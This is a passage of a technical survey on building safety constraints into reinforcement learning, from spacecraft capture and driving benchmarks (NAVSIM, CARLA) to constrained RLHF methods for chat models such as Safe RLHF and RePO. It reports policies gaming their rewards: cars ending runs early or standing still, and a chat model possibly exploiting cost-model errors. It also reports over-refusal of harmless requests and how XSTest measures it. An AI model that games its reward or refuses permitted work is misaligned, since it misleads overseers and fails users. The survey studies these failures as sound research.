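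Suppose a single constraint imposes the limit of 0.01 throughout. The approach exceeds it by 0.09 in every batch of training data, so the running maximum settles near 0.09. During capture, a drift of 0.02 is twice the limit but exceeds it by only 0.01. With a maximum probability of 0.25, the termination probability is

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03$$

The approach has made a serious violation during capture look negligible.

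The researchers split the constraint into a loose limit of 0.08 that always applies and a tight limit of 0.01 that applies only while the arms touch the debris. The tight constraint has its own running maximum, which the approach no longer affects, so the same drift now gives a ratio near 1. The researchers also doubled the maximum termination probability to 0.5, which brings the termination probability for this drift to about 0.5. The separate running maximum raises that probability ninefold, and the higher limit on termination probability doubles it again.

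Limits on the debris's own motion also apply only after contact, because the spacecraft cannot slow the tumbling before then. An earlier limit would cancel reward over motion the spacecraft cannot control.

*Phase gating* also applies to the reward and the actions. As the spacecraft gets closer, the reward shifts gradually from keeping the arms still to tracking the debris. The same signal scales the arm commands down to almost zero when the spacecraft is far away. The spacecraft's body weighs 150 kg and the debris as little as 15 kg, so pulling the debris closer takes less effort than flying to it. Scaling down the arm commands blocks this shortcut, which a penalty could only discourage.

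The full design succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. The only hard constraint was that the spacecraft's body must not collide with the debris, and it never did. The arms exceeded their force limit in 0.27% of steps. Removing the gating from both the reward and the arm commands cut success to 54.6%, while removing it from only one of them left success above 90%.

Merging the split constraints hurt performance more. The researchers trained a version with one limit that tightened on contact but kept a single scale, and its success rate was 23.8%. It reached and grasped the debris in every trial, but its body was still drifting at 0.014 metres per second at the end of successful trials, compared with 0.003 for the full design. The result fits the diagnosis, although the drop is larger than expected. An approach at 0.1 metres per second exceeds the loose limit by only 0.02, so it should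 have distorted this version's scale much less than in the example.

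## Driving scores that multiply progress by safety

Some public benchmarks rank self-driving systems by a score that multiplies progress by safety instead of adding the two. A violation that sets a factor to zero acts as a veto because the whole score becomes zero, but one that only lowers the factor takes away a share of the score, which the car can make up with more progress. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, uses both kinds of factor. The leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, lowers the score for each infraction without setting it to zero.

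### The PDM score

In a NAVSIM scene, the system receives real camera and sensor data and plans the next four seconds of driving. A simulator then moves the car along this plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, whatever the car does. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives each scene a *Predictive Driver Model score*, or PDM score, between 0 and 1:

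$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The table sorts the terms by the exchange test.

| Term | Value | Effect on the score | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist | Becomes 0 | Hard constraint |
| | 0.5 for hitting a static object | Halves | Soft penalty |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 for leaving it | Becomes 0 | Hard constraint |
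| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and direction | Loses 5/12 | Soft penalty |
| Comfort (C) | 0 for accelerating or braking too abruptly | Loses 2/12 | Soft penalty |
| Progress (EP) | Distance covered, as a share of what a rule-based planner with full information could safely cover | Gains up to 5/12 | Preference component |

Time to collision has only two possible values, like the drivable-area rule, but it is one of the terms in the average. A car that follows too closely and makes full progress therefore scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a car that keeps its distance and makes no progress.

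### A fast plan and a slow plan

Suppose a cyclist crosses the road. Plan A keeps its speed and hits the cyclist. Plan B brakes hard enough to exceed the comfort limits and covers only a tenth of the reference distance. For comparison with the PDM score, a plain weighted average could weight collisions and the drivable area at 1 each and keep the PDM score's weights of 5, 5 and 2 for the other terms.

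| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Weighted average | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The average ranks the plan that hits the cyclist above the one that brakes, and the product reverses that ranking. Raising the weight on collisions above 1.5 would also correct the average in this scene, but the product doesn't require calculating such a weight. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026), which trained a planner on NAVSIM, used reward weights of 1 for collisions, 1 for the drivable area, 0.4 each for progress and time to collision, and 0.2 for comfort. In a sum with these weights, progress, time to collision and comfort together are worth exactly as much as avoiding one collision.

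### The CARLA score and the reward for stopping

A CARLA route is much longer than a NAVSIM scene, so a car can commit many infractions on the way. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the percentage of the route completed, *R*, by a factor $p_j$ for every infraction of type *j*:

$$\text{DS} = R \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of such infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the factors with coefficients $c_j$ that add up in a denominator:

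$$\text{DS} = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under the exchange test, route completion is a preference component and every infraction in the table, including hitting a pedestrian, is a soft penalty. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50 in either version, while a car that drives 40% of the route without an infraction scores 40. Distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score. Straying more than 30 metres from the route ends the run, but the car keeps the score it has earned.

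CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants had discovered that they could score higher by ending a run early. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route:

| Route completed | Collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

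Under the old formula, the car does best by stopping after 40% of the route, because each further collision removes 40% of its accumulated score. On long routes, hardly any of the score is left. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that completes a route with 90 dangerous situations and has an 84% chance of handling each one. Its average score was 0.6 out of 100. Under the new formula, a car with a steady rate of infractions always raises its score by driving on.

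However, the new formula penalises each further infraction less. After five collisions with vehicles, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score by 18%, whereas the old formula always halved it. Stopping can also still give a higher score when the danger lies ahead. A car that has driven 80% of a route without an infraction scores 80 if it stops, 100 if it finishes safely and 50 if it finishes but hits a pedestrian. Stopping gives the higher expected score only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is above 40%, so here the formula encourages recklessness rather than caution.

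CARLA also penalises cars that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic, to discourage crawling. NAVSIM's original score has no such penalty. A car that is already standing still can stay there and score 0.58 for comfort and time to collision, and collisions while it is stationary don't count. NAVSIM's score is modelled on that of nuPlan, an older benchmark, which has an extra factor for whether the car makes progress at all.

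### What NAVSIM changed

NAVSIM's second version addresses other gaps. The original score ignored traffic lights, for example. The *extended PDM score*, as *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it, has two more factors, for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TL), and new terms for lane keeping (LK) and a further measure of comfort (EC):

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TL} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

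*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes two further changes. If the human driver in the recording also broke a rule, the system gets full marks for that rule. This avoids penalizing a car that has to cross a line to pass an obstacle, but it also suspends the hard constraint for any other way of breaking the same rule in that scene. The benchmark also retests the system from synthetic scenes near where its first plan ended and multiplies the two results, so a good recovery cannot make up for a collision in the first four seconds.

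### Training a policy on route completion

Jaeger and colleagues built a training reward with the same structure as CARLA's score. At each step, the car earns

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the car commits a fault such as speeding, which it may need to do to avoid a crash. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode and so cancels all later reward, as a full termination does for the walking robots. *T* is a further deduction of 1 for collisions and running red lights. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes just before the destination loses little more than 1 point. The researchers kept *T* small so that the car would still learn to drive.

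They compared this reward with that of Roach, an earlier system whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. The table shows driving scores on CARLA, averaged over five training runs, for two sizes of *mini-batch*, the experience used for each update of the policy.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
| Product (CaRL) | 21 | 38 |

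With the large mini-batch, the car trained on the sum learned to stay still on many routes, because it earned good rewards for position and orientation without moving. A stationary car earns nothing under the product. Some cars trained on the sum also learned to wait at green lights, because the light would soon turn red again and standing at a red light earned the full reward for correct speed.

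Roach's reward also differs in relying on hand-written rules for the desired speed and position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. The multiplicative reward allowed larger mini-batches, which let the researchers train on 300 million steps of experience, 30 times as many as before. The resulting policy scored 64, against 22 for the original Roach and 62 for the best system that learned by imitation. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test situations scored 73, although it drove more slowly and often fell below the minimum speed.

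On nuPlan, a policy trained with the product reward scored 91.3 in replayed traffic. The score rose to 93.9 when Jaeger and colleagues doubled the training data and switched to a partly additive reward, which added terms for time to collision, comfort and speed compliance to progress, weighted as in the benchmark. A nuPlan car starts at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops, so training cannot easily get stuck on a policy of standing still. On CARLA, where training can get stuck this way, the same additive reward made driving worse in preliminary tests.

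### Training a policy on the PDM score

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used the second version of NAVSIM to compare multiplying reward terms, adding them, and using constraints. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to imitate human drivers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In the constrained versions, the reward was the weighted average of progress and the other soft terms. Lagrange multipliers enforced the rules on collisions, drivable area and driving direction, each with a target violation rate of at most 1%. The table gives results on difficult real scenes.

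| Training | Extended PDM score | NC | DAC | EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Product, GRPO | 0.612 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Product, PPO | 0.589 | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 |
| Best of four weighted sums, GRPO | 0.623 | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Constraints, GRPO | 0.774 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| Constraints, PPO | 0.737 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Training on the product with GRPO lowered the score that served as the reward. The car made more progress but had more collisions. The product correctly ranks the original policy above the trained one, so the fault lies in the learning or in how well it carried over to harder scenes. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to zero scores, since the policy gets no credit for fixing one violation while another keeps the product at zero.

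GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may add to the problem. If every plan in a group is safe, small differences in progress produce advantages as large as those between a safe plan and a crash. *NoRD* (2026), which also used the PDM score as its reward, partly supports this. Standard GRPO reached 77.2, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, reached 85.6 and did better in scenes where the scores within a group varied more. But the division cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO, which doesn't compare plans in groups, also failed with the product in the experiment of Girgis and colleagues.

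The product-trained GRPO policy had also drifted an average of 6.9 metres from the human driver's path, up from 2.5 metres before reinforcement learning. *ReCogDrive* (2025) suggests that such drift matters. Reinforcement learning with NAVSIM's simulator raised its PDM score by 2.8 points to 89.6 out of 100, but training collapsed when the term keeping the policy close to human driving was too weak.

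The constrained GRPO policy made less progress but scored highest because it left the drivable area much less often. It still did so in about 7% of scenes, well above its 1% target. Its method standardises each component separately before applying the multipliers. When Girgis and colleagues combined the components first, as ordinary GRPO does, raising one multiplier also changed the influence of the others, and the score was 0.743.

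### Rare collisions in a high average

Both benchmarks average their scores, so high scores on other drives can offset one lowered by a collision. Suppose one car completes 90% of each of 20 CARLA routes without an infraction and scores 90. Another finishes all 20 but hits a pedestrian on three of them. It scores 100 on 17 routes and 50 on three, so it ranks higher with an average of 92.5.

In NAVSIM, raising progress by 0.03 in each of 1,000 scenes adds 12.5 points to the total, enough to offset 12 collisions that each reduce a perfect score to zero. Like any veto that sets the score to zero, multiplying by safety can also reward risk-taking within a scene. A cautious plan that makes half the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 0.79. A faster plan that scores 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't has a higher average score when its chance of a collision is below 21%.

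The best systems now score almost as high as people. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDM score of 94.6 for its planner, against 94.8 for the human drivers in *NAVSIM*. The planner's collision score is 99.1, which means it caused collisions in at least 0.9% of the roughly 12,000 test scenes, or more than 100. The human drivers caused none, but any scene in which they had would have been excluded, because NAVSIM removed scenes where the human scored below 80 and an at-fault collision limits the score to 50. The 0.9% is also not a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the benchmark selects difficult scenes and the other cars cannot brake to avoid the planner's car.

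*ReactDrive* (2026) reports the components separately, so readers can see the collisions. These averages still don't show which violations occurred together, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against using them to reconstruct the total. For TransFuser, one of the systems in the original NAVSIM paper, putting the average components into the formula gives 80.1, but the actual score is 84.0. The difference is largely because several failures often occur in the same scene, and once one of them reduces that scene's score to zero, the others can't lower it further.

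Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs on CARLA, reports a *success rate* beside the driving score. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a route counts as a success only if the car arrives within the time limit without a traffic violation. Extra progress on a failed route cannot raise the success rate, but a pedestrian collision and a missed stop sign count as equal failures.

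## Chat models with separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers rely on people to judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful, because no program can calculate this the way a driving simulator can calculate whether a car hit a cyclist. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge help and harm separately, then treated harm as a quantity to keep below a limit, as researchers had done with simulated robots. Their method, first released in 2023, is the starting point for most later work on constraints in chat models, including the work that criticises it.

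### Two questions for the annotators

In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses, and the other starts to give advice. The advice is more helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, but the refusal is less harmful. An annotator who can state only one preference has to merge the two judgements, and the reward model can't separate them again.

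In *Safe RLHF*, annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the judgements somewhat more consistent. Annotators agreed in 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Annotators still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements, and some of that uncertainty will carry over to a model trained on them.

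### A cost with an order and a sign

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, *R*. A limit on harm also needs a fixed zero, which rankings alone don't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a *cost model*, *C*, on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair of answers in which answer 1 is the more harmful, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma(C_1 - C_2) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_1 C_1) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

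where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and *s* is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the order, since it shrinks as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. The other two terms teach the sign. If an answer has a cost of 2 and the label "unsafe", its label term is only 0.13. If the label is "safe", the term is 2.13, and training pushes the cost down towards the negative side. In effect, each label compares the answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0.

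A cost model trained only on rankings predicted 69.5% of new rankings correctly but only 55.4% of safety labels, barely above chance. Adding the labels to the training raised the first cost model's accuracy to 74.5% on rankings and 95.6% on labels. In the two later rounds, after the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, accuracy on the labels was about 85%.

Ranking answers by harm also matters. Training reduced harm much less when the researchers replaced the cost model with a classifier that only labeled answers safe or unsafe. With a ranking, training can favor whichever of two unsafe answers is closer to acceptable, much as soft constraints gave the stumbling robot some credit for each correction.

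### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote safety as a hard constraint, with *C*(*x*, *y*) ≤ 0 for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* that the model might give. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit *d* on the average cost, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier λ, as with the simulated robots. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. The chat model trains on (*R* − λ*C*)/(1 + λ), where the division keeps the overall scale steady as λ changes. The multiplier then changes according to the recent average cost $\bar{C}$:

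$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda \, \exp\!\left(\alpha \lambda (\bar{C} - d)\right)$$

Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If the average cost is 2, λ rises to 1.22. If the average then drops to −8, λ falls to 0.96 and helpfulness gets more weight again.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Annotators judged 53.1% of its answers to the test prompts harmful. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%. Most of the reduction in the harm score came in the first two rounds. By the third, the model was already within its harm limit, and training mainly made the answers more helpful.

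Human judges also preferred the final model's answers to Alpaca's. Its Elo rating, a score based on pairwise wins, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

*Safe RLHF* also tested seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and they did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less. Training on a single overall preference, with answers from the first round, greatly improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than *Safe RLHF* did. That comparison changes both the annotation and the training objective, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The fall to 2.45% can't be attributed to the multiplier alone either, because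 every round also added new prompts and newly labelled answers.

### When harmless answers pay for a harmful one

Constraining the average answer instead of every answer let safe answers offset harmful ones again. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −3 and 2. The second answer is harmful, but the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0. A stricter limit of −3 doesn't solve the problem. If the first answer's cost falls to −9, the average is −3.5, and the model passes with the same harmful answer.

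Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. Their method, RePO, counts only positive costs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\right] \le 0$$

The costs of −3 and 2 now count as 0 and 2, so the average is 1 and the model fails. Like the limit on excess cost that Moghimi and Ávila Pires later used for robots, this rule applies to practically every case, so it restores the constraint that *Safe RLHF* had relaxed.

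Counting negative costs also gives the model a reason to be more cautious than necessary. Imagine three possible answers to one prompt, with λ at 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Score with all costs | Score with positive costs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a dangerous detail | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful answer without the detail | 6 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Refusal | 3 | −6 | 9 | 3 |

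When all costs count, the refusal scores higher because its very low cost gives it 6 extra points. When only positive costs count, the useful answer scores higher because an answer that is already safe gains nothing by being safer. Safety compensation can therefore make a model too strict on some prompts while it remains harmful on others.

In practice, RePO sorts each batch of answers by the sign of the cost. Safe answers train the model on helpfulness alone. Unsafe ones train it on helpfulness minus λ times the cost, again divided by 1 + λ. The weight λ grows by a multiple of the batch's average positive cost, up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues note that λ isn't a true Lagrange multiplier, since the standard theory usually requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can do that here because the average positive cost can't go below 0.

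By the exchange test, an unsafe answer's harm score still works as a soft penalty at any given moment. With λ at 0.5, the dangerous answer in the table would score 7 and win. RePO prevents harmless answers from offsetting a harmful one, but an answer's own helpfulness can still offset its harm until λ is large enough.

### What RePO changed

Peng and colleagues first tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer, because it already met that constraint. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

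They then compared RePO with *Safe RLHF* and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other on pairs of answers. The helpfulness column gives the change in reward model score from the starting model. The last two columns give the share of answers rated safe by the cost model and by GPT-4.

| Starting model and method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
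|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

"Untrained" here means before safety training. In the Llama model trained with *Safe RLHF*, answers with very low costs compensate for those with positive costs. The average cost is −6.92, far below zero, yet 23% of answers have a positive cost. RePO cut that share to 8.5% without making the answers less helpful on average.

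The RePO paper presents the comparison with *Safe RLHF* as a test of counting only positive costs. However, RePO also uses a weight that never falls, which could reduce harm by itself. RePO's average cost is also lower, so its answers were safer overall as well as more evenly safe.

GPT-4 rated 28% of the answers from RePO's Alpaca model unsafe, while the cost model flagged only 4%. The two evaluations used different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap. But RePO also trained the chat model against this same cost model, so the chat model may have learned to exploit some of its errors, as the medical model did with a weak judge.

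### The case for keeping the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the adjustable multiplier but keep the average constraint. Their objective deducts a fixed penalty for any excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\!\left(J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\right)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost. The formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the average before it discards negative values. For the costs of −3 and 2 and a limit of 0, the excess is max(−0.5, 0) = 0, so there is no penalty. RePO discards the negative value first and gets 1.

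Pandit and colleagues chose this order deliberately. They argue that enforcing safety for each answer would require a constraint on the worst case over all possible answers, which would make training "brittle" because one extreme answer or one mistake by the cost model could dominate every update. This is a fair objection to a method that trains on the largest violation, but RePO averages the positive costs, so one bad answer in a batch of 100 has only a hundredth of the influence. Their position is also a little awkward, because they criticise *Safe RLHF* for guaranteeing safety only on average and call guarantees for individual answers essential against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

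Their method does guarantee that if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. This holds because exceeding the limit can add at most $R_{\max}$ in reward, while the penalty is λ times the excess. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, both the extra reward and the excess can be twice as large.) With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. As with the safe value functions of Massiani and colleagues, a finite penalty is enough because the designer knows the largest possible gain.

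The guarantee applies to a perfectly optimised policy, though, and the experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial rather than the value in the theorem. The guarantee also limits only the average excess, so a policy that satisfies it can still give harmful answers.

The cost scale may affect compensation more than the formula does. Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier that scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). With a limit of 0.1, nine answers with a cost of 0 can still offset one with a cost of 1. But no answer can score below 0, so extreme caution in some answers can't make up for more harm in others. In *Safe RLHF*, where costs can be negative, one answer with a cost of −20 could offset ten with a cost of 2.

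In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, the new method beat *Safe RLHF* on harmlessness by 677 wins to 455, with 40 ties, and on helpfulness by 602 to 503, with 67 ties. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, it gave 14 unsafe answers and *Safe RLHF* gave 98, but the new method's own cost model judged the answers. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so these results don't show that a fixed penalty on average cost is better than a multiplier. They also didn't compare the new method with RePO.

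### Confidence and whole distributions

Developers can only estimate a model's average harm from a sample, so a model may appear to meet the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets some data aside for a safety test after training and releases only a model that passes.

Suppose such a test requires 95% confidence that the average cost is below 0. A model averages −0.5 on 1,000 held-out answers, and individual costs have a standard deviation of 10. The upper end of the estimate is then

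$$-0.5 + 1.645 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.02$$

so the model fails, although its measured average is within the limit. With the same results on 4,000 answers, the upper end is −0.24 and it passes. The test gives confidence that the model meets its constraint, which is different from confidence that each answer is harmless. It also depends on the test prompts resembling those that users will write.

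*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. Its method, RAD, compares the new policy with a reference policy and asks for *first-order stochastic dominance*. This means that for every level *z*, the new policy must be no more likely than the reference to give an answer with a cost above *z*:

$$P(C_{\text{new}} > z) \le P(C_{\text{ref}} > z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

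Suppose the reference's four answers have harm scores of −2, −2, −1 and 1, and the new policy's have scores of −10, −10, −10 and 3. The new policy's average is much lower, −6.75 against −1, but it fails because a quarter of its answers score above 2 and none of the reference's do. Comparing the answers in order from worst to best gives the same result, because the new policy's worst answer is worse than the reference's worst, and lower scores on the other three cannot offset that.

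Designers can also weight some positions in this line-up more heavily, for example to focus on the worst answers, as a limit on CVaR does for robots. But the comparison is relative to the reference, so if a tenth of the reference's answers are harmful, a policy with the same share of equally harmful answers still passes.

Other work keeps the original constraint but makes it easier to apply. *SafeDPO* derives a formula for the best policy under a safety constraint and uses it to train the chat model directly, without a multi-stage pipeline. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the chat model unchanged. It generates several answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest *R* − λ*C*. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so developers can find the right value by repeatedly halving a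 search range on a small set of prompts. They can set a new limit for a new application without retraining. The researchers describe the result as a soft constraint on average cost, so it has the same compensation problem as *Safe RLHF*.

### Rare and severe costs

All these constraints depend on the size of the learned costs, but the cost model learns mainly from comparisons. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 1, 2, 3 and 94, for an average of 25. A cost model that assigns them 1, 2, 3 and 4 ranks them correctly, but its average is 2.5. With a limit of 20, training would accept a policy whose true average cost is over the limit.

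*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) found this kind of error in standard preference models. These models tend to spread costs roughly symmetrically around the middle, but real costs often have a *heavy tail*, with a few values far above the rest. In robots, one violation often leads to others. For example, a robot may be stuck among obstacles after a collision and keep hitting them.

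To fix this, they add a *dead zone* above the safety boundary. For an unsafe episode, the label term in the loss changes from −log σ(*C*) to −log σ(*C* − δ), so the model has to predict a cost that is δ higher to get the same loss. They prove that this makes high learned costs more common. During training, they adjust δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in a small batch of new human labels.

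The table shows the true cost of the resulting policies in three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. The standard preference model uses the cost-learning method of *Safe RLHF*, adapted to robots.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Standard preference model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

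With the standard model, the robots exceeded the limits by 20% to 35% while counting as safe in training. Adding the dead zone brought them within the limits but reduced reward in each task. A dead zone of size δ = 0.1 changed little, while δ = 2 made the robots too cautious. Setting a stricter limit for the standard model also reduced the cost, but gave a worse balance between reward and safety. This approach also requires the designer to know how far the model underestimates the cost, which is hard when people's labels are the only evidence of the true limit.

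There is much less evidence for chat models. In a test that Li and colleagues call preliminary, the dead zone raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate for harmlessness from 76.5% to 82.1%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single answer can't set off a chain of collisions, but harm from answers may still have a heavy tail because usable instructions for a weapon do far more damage than a rude remark. A cost model that compresses this difference would also distort RePO's weighting, which depends on the size of positive costs. A veto depends only on the sign of the cost, so underestimating a severe violation doesn't affect it as long as the estimate stays above zero.

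### Switching scores or adding them

Two AI companies combined separate scores without a constraint on cost. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used a switch to choose between them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt or the answer is flagged} \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When an answer's safety score is too low, the switch uses that score alone as the final score, so no amount of helpfulness in the answer can compensate. A veto that set the final score to zero would also prevent compensation, but it would score all unsafe answers the same. With the switch, two unsafe answers can still receive different scores, so training can favor the safer one.

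The switch has two drawbacks. Like any veto, it fails if it misses a dangerous answer, which then gets its full reward for helpfulness. And helpfulness never counts on a flagged prompt, even when comparing two safe answers. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a bare refusal may score as high as a clear safety warning.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) instead add points for following written rules to the helpfulness score:

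$$R = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i \, f_i$$

where $f_i$ measures how far the answer follows rule *i* and $w_i$ is the weight of that rule. By the exchange test, every rule in this formula is a soft penalty or a preference component, so a harmful answer that is helpful enough can still win, like the delivery robot's short cut on a busy day.

The sum has an advantage on sensitive prompts because helpfulness still counts there. A designer can also correct a tendency to refuse too much by adding a rule that rewards answering harmless requests. The switch can't correct that tendency on a flagged prompt unless the safety model itself distinguishes a useful safe answer from an unnecessary refusal.

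Dai and colleagues saw hand-tuned weights between rewards and costs as a weakness of earlier methods because developers have to retune them for each application. With Meta's switch, as with other vetoes, a policy can still offset low rewards on a few dangerous prompts with higher rewards on many harmless ones.

### Refusing harmless requests

The easiest way for a chat model to satisfy any of these rules is to refuse. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, measures *over-refusal* by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. A model does well if it refuses the harmful requests and answers the others. Pandit and colleagues used it to test two chat models and both of their cost models. Each row shows how many responses a judge accepted as correct.

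| Chat model | Judge | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | People | 221 | 179 |
| | *Safe RLHF* cost model | 18 | 14 |
| | *Certifiable Safe RLHF* cost model | 225 | 187 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | People | 225 | 191 |
| | *Safe RLHF* cost model | 86 | 51 |
| | *Certifiable Safe RLHF* cost model | 241 | 193 |

The older cost model rejected nearly everything, including most of the correct refusals. It appears to react to words rather than meaning. In another test, the cost model classified a response as unsafe even though it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. On 1,000 other prompts, people confirmed that at least 714 of the *Safe RLHF* chat model's answers were safe, but its own cost model classified only 86 of those as safe.

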